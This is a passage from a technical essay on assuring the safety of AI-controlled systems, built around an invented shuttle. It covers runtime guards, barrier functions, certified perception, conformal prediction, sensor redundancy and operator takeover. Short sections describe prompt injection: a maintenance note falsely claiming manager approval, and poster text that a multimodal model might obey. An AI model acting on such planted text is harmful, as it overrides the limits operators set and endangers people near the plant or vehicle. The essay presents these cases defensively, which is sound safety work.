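Full braking is a convenient fallback because a stationary shuttle is usually safe. Many systems have no safe stopped state. An aircraft can't stop in the air. A ventilator that switches itself off can kill the patient, so its fallback has to be something like a fixed breathing rate and an alarm. Bloomfield and Rushby note that even a nuclear shutdown can require both automatic action and expert operators, as it did at Fukushima.

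Road vehicles have a milder form of the same problem. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi there dragged an injured woman along the road as it pulled over after hitting her.

Suppose a lorry follows the invented shuttle at 10 m/s, and its driver takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². If the shuttle also brakes at 5 m/s², the lorry needs a gap of 15 m to avoid hitting it. If the shuttle brakes at only 2.5 m/s², a gap of just under 6 m is enough. But the shuttle then needs 25 m to stop instead of 15 m, so the guard has to intervene 10 m earlier, when it's less certain that the object ahead is a real obstacle, and interventions become more frequent.

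One solution is to use several layers of control, as Bloomfield and Rushby describe in nuclear plants. An operational system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system nudges it back when it approaches the edge of its safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if that fails. Only the shutdown system has to meet the full safety target. The limitation system makes shutdowns rare, avoiding disruption and expense.

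They suggest the same for cars. Suppose the main AI classifies an object as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. Emergency braking alone would stop the car violently at the last moment. A separate safety system, which may itself use AI, could treat the object as an unknown obstruction and change lanes well before then. The main AI must also account for how the safety system behaves. Otherwise it will plan manoeuvres that are safe but trigger the emergency brakes.

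### Filters that change a command as little as possible

A Simplex guard waits until the last safe moment and then takes over completely. A filter makes small corrections earlier. One kind of filter uses a control barrier function, a formula whose value is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The shuttle's margin h can serve as one. The filter lets h shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

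rate of change of h ≥ −αh

The designer chooses the constant α. Among all the commands that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the AI requested. For a stationary obstacle, working out how h changes with time turns the condition into an upper limit on the shuttle's acceleration u:

u ≤ (αh − v) / (τ + v/b)

At 10 m/s in normal conditions, the denominator is 0.5 + 10/5 = 2.5. With α = 1 per second and a person 25 m ahead, h is 10 m and the limit is zero, so the shuttle may hold its speed but not accelerate. It must brake at no less than 2 m/s² when the person is 20 m away, and 4 m/s² at 15 m. If the planner already brakes at 3 m/s² with the person 20 m away, the filter doesn't change its command. With α = 2, the filter wouldn't require braking until the person was closer than 20 m, but the required braking would then rise twice as steeply. A higher α therefore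 makes corrections rarer but sharper.

Engineers have to prove that the machine can always carry out the filter's commands. In this example it can, because the formula never requires more than 5 m/s² while h is zero or more. But on wet leaves the shuttle can only reach 2.5 m/s², and a filter still set for dry ground may require 4 m/s². The calculation above also assumes that commands take effect at once. A proof for a real vehicle would have to include the delay and the time between calculations.

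Two barrier functions can also conflict. If one requires braking of at least 4 m/s² to protect a person ahead, and the other allows no more than 2.5 m/s² to prevent a collision with the lorry behind, no command satisfies both. The designer has to decide beforehand which one takes priority.

Barrier functions suit quantities that vary smoothly, such as speed. For discrete choices, such as opening a door or entering a junction, engineers can use a shield. They model the machine and its surroundings as a finite set of states and compute in advance the states from which the machine can stay safe indefinitely, whatever the surroundings do. In operation, the shield blocks any action that would take the machine out of those safe states.

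Unlike a simple rule, a shield looks ahead. Suppose the shuttle's route crosses a railway. A rule that covered only the next moment would let the shuttle drive onto an empty crossing, since that is harmless in itself. A shield would block the move until there was a free space on the far side, because a queue there could trap the shuttle on the rails. The proof holds only if the model includes everything the surroundings can do. A car that reversed into the free space would break the guarantee unless the model allowed for it. The size of the model is also a limit, since twenty yes-or-no facts already give about a million states.

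### Guards that have to see

All of these calculations depend on the distance d, which on a street may have to come from a neural network. This is a known weakness of the dependability perspective and the main objection to the approach.

Conventional systems can enforce some safety limits. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect the boundary, and a conventional guidance system can turn the drone back. On a street, simple guards leave large gaps in protection. They cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and not at all effective against side collisions at junctions. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) can also fail to protect a pedestrian if it shares the main system's model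 of the road and that model omits her.

Jackson and colleagues explain why a simplified perception system inside the guard doesn't solve this. They want a guard to be verifiable, to intervene only when necessary, and to prevent harm across a wide range of ordinary conditions, but they argue that a conventional guard for a self-driving car can't do all three. Their example is a lidar guard in snow. If it brakes only when 10% of its laser points come back from close range, it will miss a motorcycle that covers fewer points than that, but a much lower threshold would make it brake for snowflakes. Software that tells snowflakes from obstacles would fix both problems, but its complexity would make the guard hard to verify.

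Certified Control relies on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The main controller filters snow out of the lidar data, then sends the guard a certificate containing the proposed action and a selection of lidar points as evidence that the road is clear. In the design, the sensor signs its readings digitally, so the controller can choose among them but can't invent any. The guard checks that every point lies beyond the stopping distance, that the points span the whole lane, and that the gaps between them are small. If no gap exceeds 20 cm in either direction, for instance, then nothing both taller and wider than 20 cm can be within the stopping distance. If the controller misclassifies a fallen branch as snow and deletes its points, the remaining points have too large a gap and the guard rejects the certificate.

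Jackson and colleagues built this for a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The guard accepted good certificates in the confetti and rejected those with holes where the cables were. It has 32 lines of code, short enough to prove correct by hand, while the controller functions that produced the certificate have 2,162. Of those, 2,064 belong to two general-purpose software libraries, so the comparison somewhat overstates the saving. But a real car's perception system would be far larger than this one, so the saving could well be greater in practice.

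The guard can't distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock of the same size, and it can miss a tall, thin pole. Its guarantee also depends on the lidar and the brakes. A bug in the controller can produce a bad certificate on a clear road and cause a needless stop, which Jackson and colleagues admit is a problem where interventions are themselves risky. The method also needs a controller that can justify its actions with evidence, and a single network that turns images directly into steering commands may not be able to do that.

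Another approach is to simplify what the guard has to perceive. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which a guard uses lidar and a conventional geometric algorithm to detect obstacles without identifying them. Its designers derived the conditions under which the algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle. The obstacle must be above a minimum height, which increases linearly with its distance. If the guard detects an obstacle that the main AI has missed, the guard brings the vehicle to a full stop.

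This limits the speed. Suppose the shuttle's guard is certain to detect anything taller than 10 cm plus 2 cm for every metre of distance. At 15 m it detects everything above 40 cm, including any pedestrian on their feet. It is certain to detect a person lying in the road, 30 cm high, only within 10 m, and the shuttle can stop in that distance only if it travels at 7.8 m/s or less. On a motorway at 30 m/s, a vehicle with the same brakes would need 105 m to stop. At that distance the guard is certain to detect only objects taller than 2.2 m, which excludes people, so with numbers like these a simple guard could work for a slow shuttle but not for a fast car.

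Perception Simplex's other weakness is that it stops for things that aren't in the way, such as a car parked in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues designed Synergistic Simplex to reduce these unnecessary stops by letting the guard and the AI exchange information.

When the guard rejects a command, it reports the violated constraint to the AI and requests another command. If the new command passes the check, the vehicle carries it out; otherwise, the fallback takes over. This design is easy to prove safe because the vehicle executes only commands that the guard has verified or the fallback, which is assumed to be safe.

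Letting the guard use the AI's output is more controversial. The guard uses the AI's estimate of where the lanes are, so that it brakes fully only for obstacles in the vehicle's lane and just releases the accelerator for those in the next one. According to Bansal and colleagues, certification standards prohibit safety functions from using unverified output like this. They argue that the guard may use an AI function if no information flows between that function and the obstacle detector in either direction. They exclude functions that feed the detector because one error could then affect both the detector and the guard, and functions that depend on the detector's output because their analysis does not cover the resulting loop.

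The lane link was tested in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each design in each situation, and the AI was made to ignore a stationary obstacle.

| Design | Obstacle in the vehicle's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: runs that reached the end | Average time for those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
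| Synergistic Simplex (lane link only) | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The improvement from one completed run to seven is large, even for so few runs. The tests took place in clear daylight without traffic. Bansal and colleagues tested the other link in a different simulator, so they never ran the complete design in one vehicle. In that simulator, the planner found a safe way past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs. The researchers assume that sensors don't fail, lane estimates are correct and obstacles don't move towards the vehicle. They suggest that the last assumption suits motorways with separated carriageways, but it rules out a pedestrian who steps into the road.

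The assumption about lanes deserves the most scrutiny. Bansal and colleagues reason that a vehicle with wrong lane estimates is in danger anyway, because it may drift into oncoming traffic. That's true, but their own formulas show an additional danger when both the lane estimate and the obstacle detector are wrong. Say that a lane error causes a failure directly with probability 0.1, that a missed obstacle causes one with probability 0.5 if nothing corrects it, and that a lane error misleads the guard with probability 0.4. With both errors present, the chance of failure is

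- 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 55% for the AI alone,
- 10% for Perception Simplex, and
- 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 28% for Synergistic Simplex.

The added risk is marginal, as Bansal and colleagues claim, only if lane errors and missed obstacles rarely occur at the same time. Their definition of independence doesn't ensure this, because it rules out a path from one function to the other but allows a common cause. In their test, a single network computed both the lanes and the obstacles from the same camera and lidar data, so dirt on the camera could spoil both. An assessor of this design should ask for measurements of how often the two errors coincide.

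Bloomfield and Rushby add the option of using several simple guards, each for a narrow set of conditions. Forward radar with emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while cameras with conventional image processing and speed control might suit an open road. Another component then has to recognise the current conditions and select the right guard, and that component also needs assurance. They think this task may be simple enough to do without AI.

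None of these replies gives a fast car in mixed traffic a guard that is simple, proven and unobtrusive. They do simplify the perception task, because the system has to detect whether anything is in a particular space rather than identify everything around the vehicle and predict what it will do next. That simpler check may be enough to guard a vehicle as slow as the shuttle.

### ARIA's gatekeeper programme

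The most ambitious plan of this kind was *Safeguarded AI*, a £59m programme run by ARIA, a British government research funding agency. It originally set out to build a "gatekeeper" for powerful AI in fields such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. The gatekeeper resembles Certified Control on a much larger scale. An AI would have to supply mathematical evidence that its output met a written safety specification, and a checker would let through only output that passed.

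The plan has since changed substantially. In *Safeguarded AI*, her revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that the original 2024 version was also intended to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers of this kind. She says the plan changed because AI advanced faster than the programme had expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. ARIA cancelled the machine learning development part of the programme and moved its £18m into tools that help AI agents write mathematical models and proofs. The applications now start with cybersecurity, where teams build software with machine-checked proofs of its key security properties.

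Physical systems remain a later goal. Ammann still lists among the possible results a main controller with a monitor and a backup controller, certified as a whole, which is essentially a Simplex system. The programme ends in late 2027. Its main precedent is an American military research project in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by security testers, including on a helicopter with a crew. That is good evidence that proofs can protect software against intruders, but weaker evidence about gatekeepers for power grids, where the proof also depends on a model of the physical world that someone has to show is right. In 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby called proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative.

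### Language models that propose plant actions

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read alarms, procedures and sensor values and suggest what to do about a fault. Zheng and colleagues want these models to help with perception and planning but not to control the machine directly, and they place a Simplex-style layer beneath them.

A model that only makes suggestions can still cause harm if someone carries them out. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may identify a fault correctly and still recommend the wrong action. For example, it may recognise that a chemical reactor has lost cooling but propose a step that violates the procedure, relies on a doubtful flow measurement, exceeds the model's authority, or comes too late. Conversely, a model that can't identify the fault may sensibly recommend holding the plant steady and calling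 an engineer. A test that scored only diagnoses would rank the first model above the second, even though the second gave the better recommendation.

ADMITBench, a framework for testing proposed actions, defines three levels of authority for an AI model. At the lowest level, the model may explain, recommend checks and suggest escalation. At the middle level, it may propose limited corrections for a person to approve. At the highest, it may propose actions within a fixed vocabulary and operating range. This authority can shrink during an incident, for instance when sensor data become unreliable, but the model can't expand it by outputting a claim that it needs more.

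Each proposal has to pass five checks, which cover

- whether the record is complete,
- whether the evidence is valid,
- whether the model has understood the hazard,
- whether the authority and procedures permit the action, and
- what the action would do to the plant.

A proposal that fails any of the checks gets no overall score, so an excellent explanation can't make up for a forbidden action. "Verify", "hold" and "escalate" count as valid answers when the situation calls for them. In one test case on a distillation column, the model has to escalate because it lacks the authority to act.

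Ordinary software with written rules makes these decisions, not the model under test or another language model. This separation matters even more in a working plant. An instruction in a model's prompt, such as "never open this valve without approval", is only text, and other text can outweigh it. If a maintenance note contains the words "the shift manager has approved full control", the model may act on them. Separate software that looks up the approval in the plant's own records is not affected by the note.

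Suppose a language model helps the control room for the invented shuttle. The model's account can send requests only to a small gateway program, and only the gateway holds the credentials for the command network. It accepts "slow down" and "wait at the next stop" and rejects everything else, including a well-argued request to raise the speed limit. Engineers then have to prove that the gateway works and that there is no other route to the shuttle. They also have to check that each permitted command is safe whenever it arrives. Waiting at a stop is harmless, but the shuttle could be in danger if it slows down on a railway crossing.

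ADMITBench evaluates recorded proposals offline, so it is not itself such a gateway. Its developers, who work at the company Refiant and at Imperial College London, say that a pass doesn't certify that a model or a plant is safe. The August 2026 draft covers two simulated processes, both written by the ADMITBench project, and reports no results for any language model, so it doesn't establish how often a correct diagnosis leads to a bad action.

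Its verdicts also depend on the rules and data that people supply. If a flow meter is stuck at a normal reading and nobody has marked it as suspect, a proposal to open a valve can be dangerous even though it is within the model's authority, follows the procedure and is consistent with all the available evidence.

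## Checking sensor data and the model's reading of it

The best-known case of a bad reading like the stuck flow meter's comes from the Boeing 737 MAX. An automatic function called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became too steep. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, that sensor read about 20 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after a similar false reading. The two crashes killed 346 people.

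MCAS contained no AI. Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong, but not which one. Boeing could accept this limitation because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. The invented shuttle can't drive without obstacle detection, so it has to slow down or stop when its sensors disagree.

### What a reading has to carry

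Suppose the shuttle's network sends the planner "pedestrian, 20". An interface contract of the kind Zheng and colleagues propose would add fields like these.

| Field | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Metres | The planner reads 20 feet, or 6 m, and brakes hard for no reason |
| Coordinate frame | Distance from the front bumper | The network measures from a camera 2 m behind the bumper, so the person is only 18 m from the bumper |
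| Time stamp | The moment the camera took the picture | The reading is 0.3 s old, and the shuttle is now 3 m closer |
| Period of validity | 0.2 s | The camera fails, and the planner keeps using its last reading |
| Uncertainty | 45% pedestrian, distance within 1.2 m | The planner treats a guess as a measurement |
| Explicit "unknown" | "Object of unknown type" or "camera blocked" | An empty list of objects could mean a clear road or a blind camera |

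Many interfaces send only a list of detected objects, so they send the same empty list when the camera is covered in mud as when the street is empty.

Zheng and colleagues also want the contract to state the assumptions behind a component's outputs, such as the quality of the sensor data, the longest acceptable delay and the operating domain. If an assumption fails, the component should report "unknown" or "degraded" instead of continuing to send labels. The contract has to change with the model. If the team retrains the shuttle's network for winter, for example, the 1.2 m in the table no longer applies, and they have to measure the error again.

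The planner also needs a rule for "unknown", because the extra field achieves nothing if the planner treats an unknown object as a clear road. The planner could treat an unknown object like any other doubtful shape. If a camera is blocked, it could limit the shuttle's speed so that the shuttle can stop within the distance the other sensors still cover.

### Old readings and false certainty

Suppose the shuttle's camera freezes for one second, just as a person steps out 20 m ahead. The planner still receives pictures of an empty road. When the camera recovers, the person is 10 m away. The shuttle covers 5 m during its normal delay, brakes over the last 5 m and hits the person at about 7 m/s. With a working camera, it would have stopped 5 m short of the person.

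When a camera keeps sending the same picture, a time stamp reveals the problem only if the camera added it when it took the picture. If the receiving computer adds the time stamp on arrival, the old picture will seem up to date. A frame counter inside the camera helps, as does comparing successive pictures, because sensor noise makes any two real pictures differ in at least a few pixels.

Engineers can test such checks by adding faults to recorded data. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts camera, lidar and radar faults by origin into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. Its free toolkit can add 94 kinds of fault at four levels of severity, and it labels every affected frame so that a team can count how many its checks detect. The faults are synthetic, and the toolkit doesn't show how often each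 one occurs on the road. But it addresses a gap, because most models for detecting sensor faults learn from data dominated by bad weather, and a check that works in rain may never have been tested on a bent camera bracket. If the shuttle's bracket turned by 2 degrees, a person 20 m away would appear 0.7 m to one side, possibly outside the shuttle's path.

A fresh reading from a healthy sensor can still lead to a dangerous command if the network is overconfident in interpreting it. A network is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur, so that about 10% of the shapes it rates as 10% likely to be a person are people. Suppose the planner brakes unless the probability of a person is below 5%. The network rates a dark shape as 98.2% shadow and 1.8% person, and the shuttle drives on. If 12% of the shapes with this rating are people, the planner has given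 a dangerous command even though it followed its rule.

One common remedy is temperature scaling. Before a network outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score for each label, here 4 for "shadow" and 0 for "person". Raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total gives 98.2% and 1.8%. Temperature scaling first divides all the scores by a constant, which engineers choose so that the probabilities fit a set of labelled images kept out of training. With a constant of 2, the scores become 2 and 0 and the probabilities 88% and 12%, so the planner brakes. "Shadow" is still the most likely label, so the network's benchmark accuracy doesn't change.

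A single constant corrects overconfidence on average, but a model can perform much worse than its average in some conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested YOLOv12, a widely used type of object detector, on pictures from a driving dataset. It found 65% of the 24,650 people in them, a count that includes small, distant figures, and it did equally well in clear daylight. In fog at dawn or dusk it found 5 of 22. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 45%, but even 45% is far below the average.

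Herd and colleagues estimate the detection rate separately for each combination of weather and light, with more uncertainty where data are scarce. Their test data contained a single truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed. Their method puts the detection rate for that case at 33% rather than zero and marks the figure as highly uncertain. The system also has to identify the current conditions correctly. When the researchers deliberately labelled results from clear days as foggy dawns, the estimate for fog became too optimistic.

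### Implausible readings and unfamiliar scenes

A system can detect some errors because they imply physically impossible events, such as a pedestrian moving 5 m in a tenth of a second or a parked car vanishing. Comparing the wheel sensors with the camera would also reveal the skid on ice, because the wheels would be still while the camera image kept moving.

Most perception systems include a tracker, which keeps a record of objects from one picture to the next so that the system doesn't lose an object when the detector briefly misses it. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives the example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle, where the tracker drops the vehicle after nine misses in a row and five more lead to a crash. If the detector missed the vehicle in 3% of pictures and the misses were independent, the probability of 14 in a row would be about 5 × 10⁻²².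 But successive pictures are nearly identical, so whatever causes one miss will often cause the next, and long runs of misses are far more likely than that.

A plausibility check can cause harm if it deletes every reading that fails it. A cyclist who rides out from behind a van appears suddenly in the data, just like a sensor error. The check should label such a reading "unknown" and pass it to the planner, so that the planner can slow the vehicle.

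Physical rules don't help when the network labels an unfamiliar scene wrongly but consistently. Kshirsagar says in *Trustworthy AI for Safety-Critical Perception and Decision Systems* that confident errors are more dangerous than abstentions and that systems should recognise unfamiliar inputs. One way to do this is to record the network's internal activity on its training images and measure how far its activity on a new image is from that record. If the distance exceeds a chosen threshold, the system reports "unknown".

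The threshold is hard to set. If 5% of ordinary images exceed it, the shuttle's ten images a second will produce 1,800 false alarms an hour. To cut that to one an hour, the team has to raise the threshold until only one ordinary image in 36,000 exceeds it, and many strange images will then pass too. The network can also be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. It may easily detect a bright purple bus but miss a person in a dark coat at dusk, even though its training images include plenty of people in dark coats. This kind of detector is useful as an extra alarm, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the network is right.

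### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a record of past errors into a margin with a known failure rate. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard rule, which ranks n errors from smallest to largest and sets the margin to the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the allowed failure rate. Suppose the shuttle's team compares the network's distance estimates with the true distances for 999 objects that were not in its training data. For 99% coverage, 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the team uses the 990th smallest error. If that error is 1.2 m, an object that the network estimates to be 16.2 m away is at least 15 m away with 99% probability. The planner's required gap therefore grows from 15 m to 16.2 m.

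If the next error arises in the same way as the 999 recorded errors, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the errors are ranked by size. In 990 of those places, it is no larger than the 990th smallest recorded error. This proof doesn't depend on how the network works, which makes the method attractive for components that nobody fully understands.

A stricter guarantee needs more data. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the team would need at least 9,999 measured errors. With exactly 9,999, the margin would equal the largest error, so a single outlier could determine the gap for the whole fleet.

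The same idea works for boxes and labels. Ries and colleagues add a margin to each side of the box that a detector draws around an object, and allow each side a quarter of the total failure rate. They also scale the margins with the detector's own estimate of its uncertainty, so that harder objects get wider margins. On three driving datasets, this improved a combined score for width and errors by up to 39% without reducing coverage. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025), a project with Airbus, enlarges the box around a runway for a camera-based landing system.

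For labels, the output is a set, such as "shadow or pedestrian", and the shuttle's planner would brake if the set included "pedestrian". Sets are useful only if they are small. *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) reports 99% coverage and an average of 1.06 labels per set for ten kinds of fault in railway track circuits, which detect trains.

### What the 99% leaves out

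The guarantee is an average over everything in the calibration data. If 90% of the shuttle's driving is by day and the margin always holds then, it can fail one time in ten at night and still hold 99% of the time overall. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that average coverage doesn't imply coverage for any subgroup. The team can calibrate day and night separately, but it then needs enough errors from each. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) divides up the system's possible states because perception errors vary with them. For the shuttle, that could mean one margin for objects within 10 m and another for those farther away.

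A more serious omission concerns objects that the network never detects. The 1.2 m margin applies to a distance estimate, and the network produces no estimate for a person it misses. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that methods which measure coverage only on detected objects ignore missed ones. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise 99% coverage for a detector that misses a third of all pedestrians. An assessor should ask whether the percentage is of all objects or only of those detected.

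The guarantee also fails under distribution shift, because new errors no longer arise in the same way as the recorded ones. In one experiment in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), a standard margin of about 20 m covered only 66.9% of cases after a shift. Corrected methods restored the coverage with margins of 30 to 37 m. If the shuttle's margin grew in the same proportion, it would be about 1.8 to 2.2 m. But these corrections require the team to state in advance how large the shift could be, which is hard to predict reliably.

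Some reports of robustness to shift depend on how the model was calibrated or which shift was tested. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) describes a model for predicting movement that kept its coverage near the 90% target in five places absent from its training data. However, the researchers had calibrated it on half of the test data from each new place, so the calibration data matched the conditions of use. This supports recalibrating in every new place, but it doesn't show that an old margin would still hold there. In a second test, they calibrated on slow traffic and tested on fast traffic, and coverage rose to 99.8% because the fast vehicles happened to be easier to predict. A shift towards harder cases would have lowered coverage.

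Using the margin can itself cause a shift. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that new margins change how the controllers behave, which may change the errors. With a required gap of 16.2 m, the shuttle brakes earlier, people on the street react differently, and the network receives images unlike those in the calibration set. The team should measure the errors again with the new margin.

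### Two channels and their shared failures

Margins can't protect a person whom the network has missed, but a second channel might detect them. Suppose the shuttle's guard has a camera channel and a lidar channel, each of which misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, and either can trigger the brakes. If the misses are independent, the guard misses 1 obstacle in a million, a hundredth of its target rate of 1 in 10,000.

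Now suppose that a share β of each channel's misses has a common cause, such as fog, that affects both channels together. With p for the miss rate of one channel, the chance that both miss is

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

| Share of misses with a common cause | Chance that both channels miss | Meets the target of 1 in 10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | Yes |
| 5% | About 5 in 100,000 | Yes |
| 20% | About 2 in 10,000 | No |

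The limit is just under 10%. Beyond the first few per cent, almost all the risk comes from misses that both channels share, so reducing either channel's other misses hardly helps. Adding a third channel doesn't help either if it fails in the same fog.

The rule for combining sensor channels also affects how many pedestrians a vehicle responds to. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector over the same driving scenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 objects. Both found 28.4% of the pedestrians, the camera alone found 13.7% and the lidar alone 20.8%. A vehicle would therefore respond to 62.9% of pedestrians if it braked when either detector found one, but to 28.4% if it braked only when both did. These figures cover all distances, including people more than 50 m away. Braking when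 either detector reports a person also means braking for the false alarms of both.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed a compromise: three subsystems vote, and the majority decides. A false alarm from just one subsystem then can't stop the car. If each subsystem missed 1 time in 1,000, independently of the others, the majority would miss about 3 times in a million. This approach also relies on misses being close to independent, and they name fog, heavy rain and snow as conditions that appear to cause misses in both cameras and lidar.

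The table derives each detector's misses from Cao and colleagues' figures. To show how independent the two channels were, it compares how often both detectors missed the same object with how often they would have if their misses were independent. A correlation of 0 means the misses are unrelated, and 1 means the detectors always miss the same objects.

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss, if independent | Correlation |
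|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, show how such numbers affect a redundant system. If two channels each have a small miss rate p and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss with probability of about ρp + p². The correlation has almost the same effect as the common-cause share. If each of the shuttle's channels misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, both would miss about 1.6 obstacles in 10,000 with a correlation of 0.16 and about 2.9 with a correlation of 0.29, and neither rate meets the target.

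This is a warning rather than a prediction. The detectors in Cao and colleagues' study missed far more than 1 object in 1,000, partly because a badly placed box counted as a miss. Very rare misses could be more or less correlated than the ones they measured. Their data also don't separate good weather from bad.

Two networks that share a sensor tend to make mistakes on the same inputs. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters and small photographs, and found error correlations of 0.57 to 0.74. Using different network designs made almost no difference, but using different training images lowered the correlation for letters from 0.71 to 0.58. When each network viewed a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the correlation fell to about 0.25. Training networks to make different mistakes pushed the correlation for letters below 0.3, but reduced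 their average accuracy from 91% to about 72%. These are toy tasks with high error rates, so the exact figures won't apply on a real street, but the results are a good reason to reject any safety argument that assumes, without evidence, that networks fail independently.

Using different sensor technologies is the best available remedy for weaknesses that sensors share. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), this can reduce shared weaknesses but not eliminate them. In the framework's example from outside perception, a car that loses steering control on a slippery road may fall back on braking, but the slippery road makes the brakes less effective too.

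An assessor should also check that there really are two channels. Many vehicles feed camera and lidar data into one network, which learns how far to rely on each. This often improves detection, but a single network can fail as a whole, so the arithmetic for two channels doesn't apply. Possenti and colleagues add that combining sensors this way can hide a failing sensor without identifying it. The shuttle could then drive for weeks on the camera alone, much as MCAS relied on one sensor, without anyone noticing that the lidar was dead. Each channel needs its own health check and its own connection to the brakes.

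Gottschalk and colleagues also found that proving the correlation is low enough takes roughly as much data as testing the complete system directly. For the shuttle, a claim that less than 10% of misses have a common cause needs separate evidence, because the good record of each individual channel doesn't establish it.

### Deliberate deception

All of these probabilities depend on the assumption that nobody is choosing the inputs. Someone trying to deceive a sensor can pick the rare case on purpose, and a conformal margin does not cover errors designed by an attacker.

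Different kinds of interference can affect the interface between a vehicle's sensors and its AI model. False signals can make a nonexistent obstacle appear, hide a real one or shift the vehicle's estimated position. An altered road sign can make the network output the wrong speed limit. A model that handles both images and language may treat words on a poster as an instruction and change its plan.

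The shuttle can guard against false signals by comparing sensors that work on different physical principles and treating a disagreement as "unknown". An attacker then has to deceive both sensors at once and keep the deception consistent as the shuttle moves. Jackson and colleagues use digital signatures to stop a controller inventing lidar points. A signature proves that a reading came from a particular sensor and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the scene in front of the sensor was genuine.

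The shuttle's speed limiter is one defence against an altered sign, because no sign can change it. Checking a sign reading against a stored map of speed limits can also reveal an implausible value. The safest rule for text in a scene is to treat it as data, not as instructions. The planner can respond to a road-closure sign by becoming more cautious, but text must not be able to raise a limit or switch off a check. The guard should not accept any language as input.

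If the shuttle stops whenever its sensors disagree, anyone who can make them disagree can stop it, perhaps on a railway crossing. Its fallback therefore has to depend on where it is, and the supervisor needs an alert when stops cluster at one spot. To test this, a tester can replace one channel's output with anything they like on a closed track and check whether the shuttle still avoids every obstacle and never stops where stopping is dangerous.

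## When people have to take over

A shuttle that stops because its sensors disagree is usually safe for the moment, but a person has to resolve the problem before it drives on. That person is also a safeguard against the AI's mistakes only if they can notice the danger, understand it, decide what to do and act before harm occurs, but designers are often tempted to count on them anyway. Suppose a remote operator looks after several of the invented shuttles, and someone steps out 20 m ahead of one of them.

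| Stage | What the operator has to do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hear the alert and open that shuttle's video | 1.5 s |
| Understand | Find the person in the picture and judge where they are going | 2 s |
| Decide | Choose between stopping, slowing and leaving the shuttle alone | 1 s |
| Act | Press "stop" and wait for the brakes to take hold | 0.5 s |

In those 5 s the shuttle travels 50 m. It reaches the person after 2 s, while the operator is still making sense of the picture. The supervisor in an earlier example took only 1.5 s because they were already watching and only had to approve a stop. Automatic braking needs only 15 m to stop the shuttle, including its own delay. The operator could stop it within 20 m only if it were travelling at no more than 3.7 m/s, or about 13 km/h. The operator therefore gets no credit in the risk budget for protecting pedestrians.

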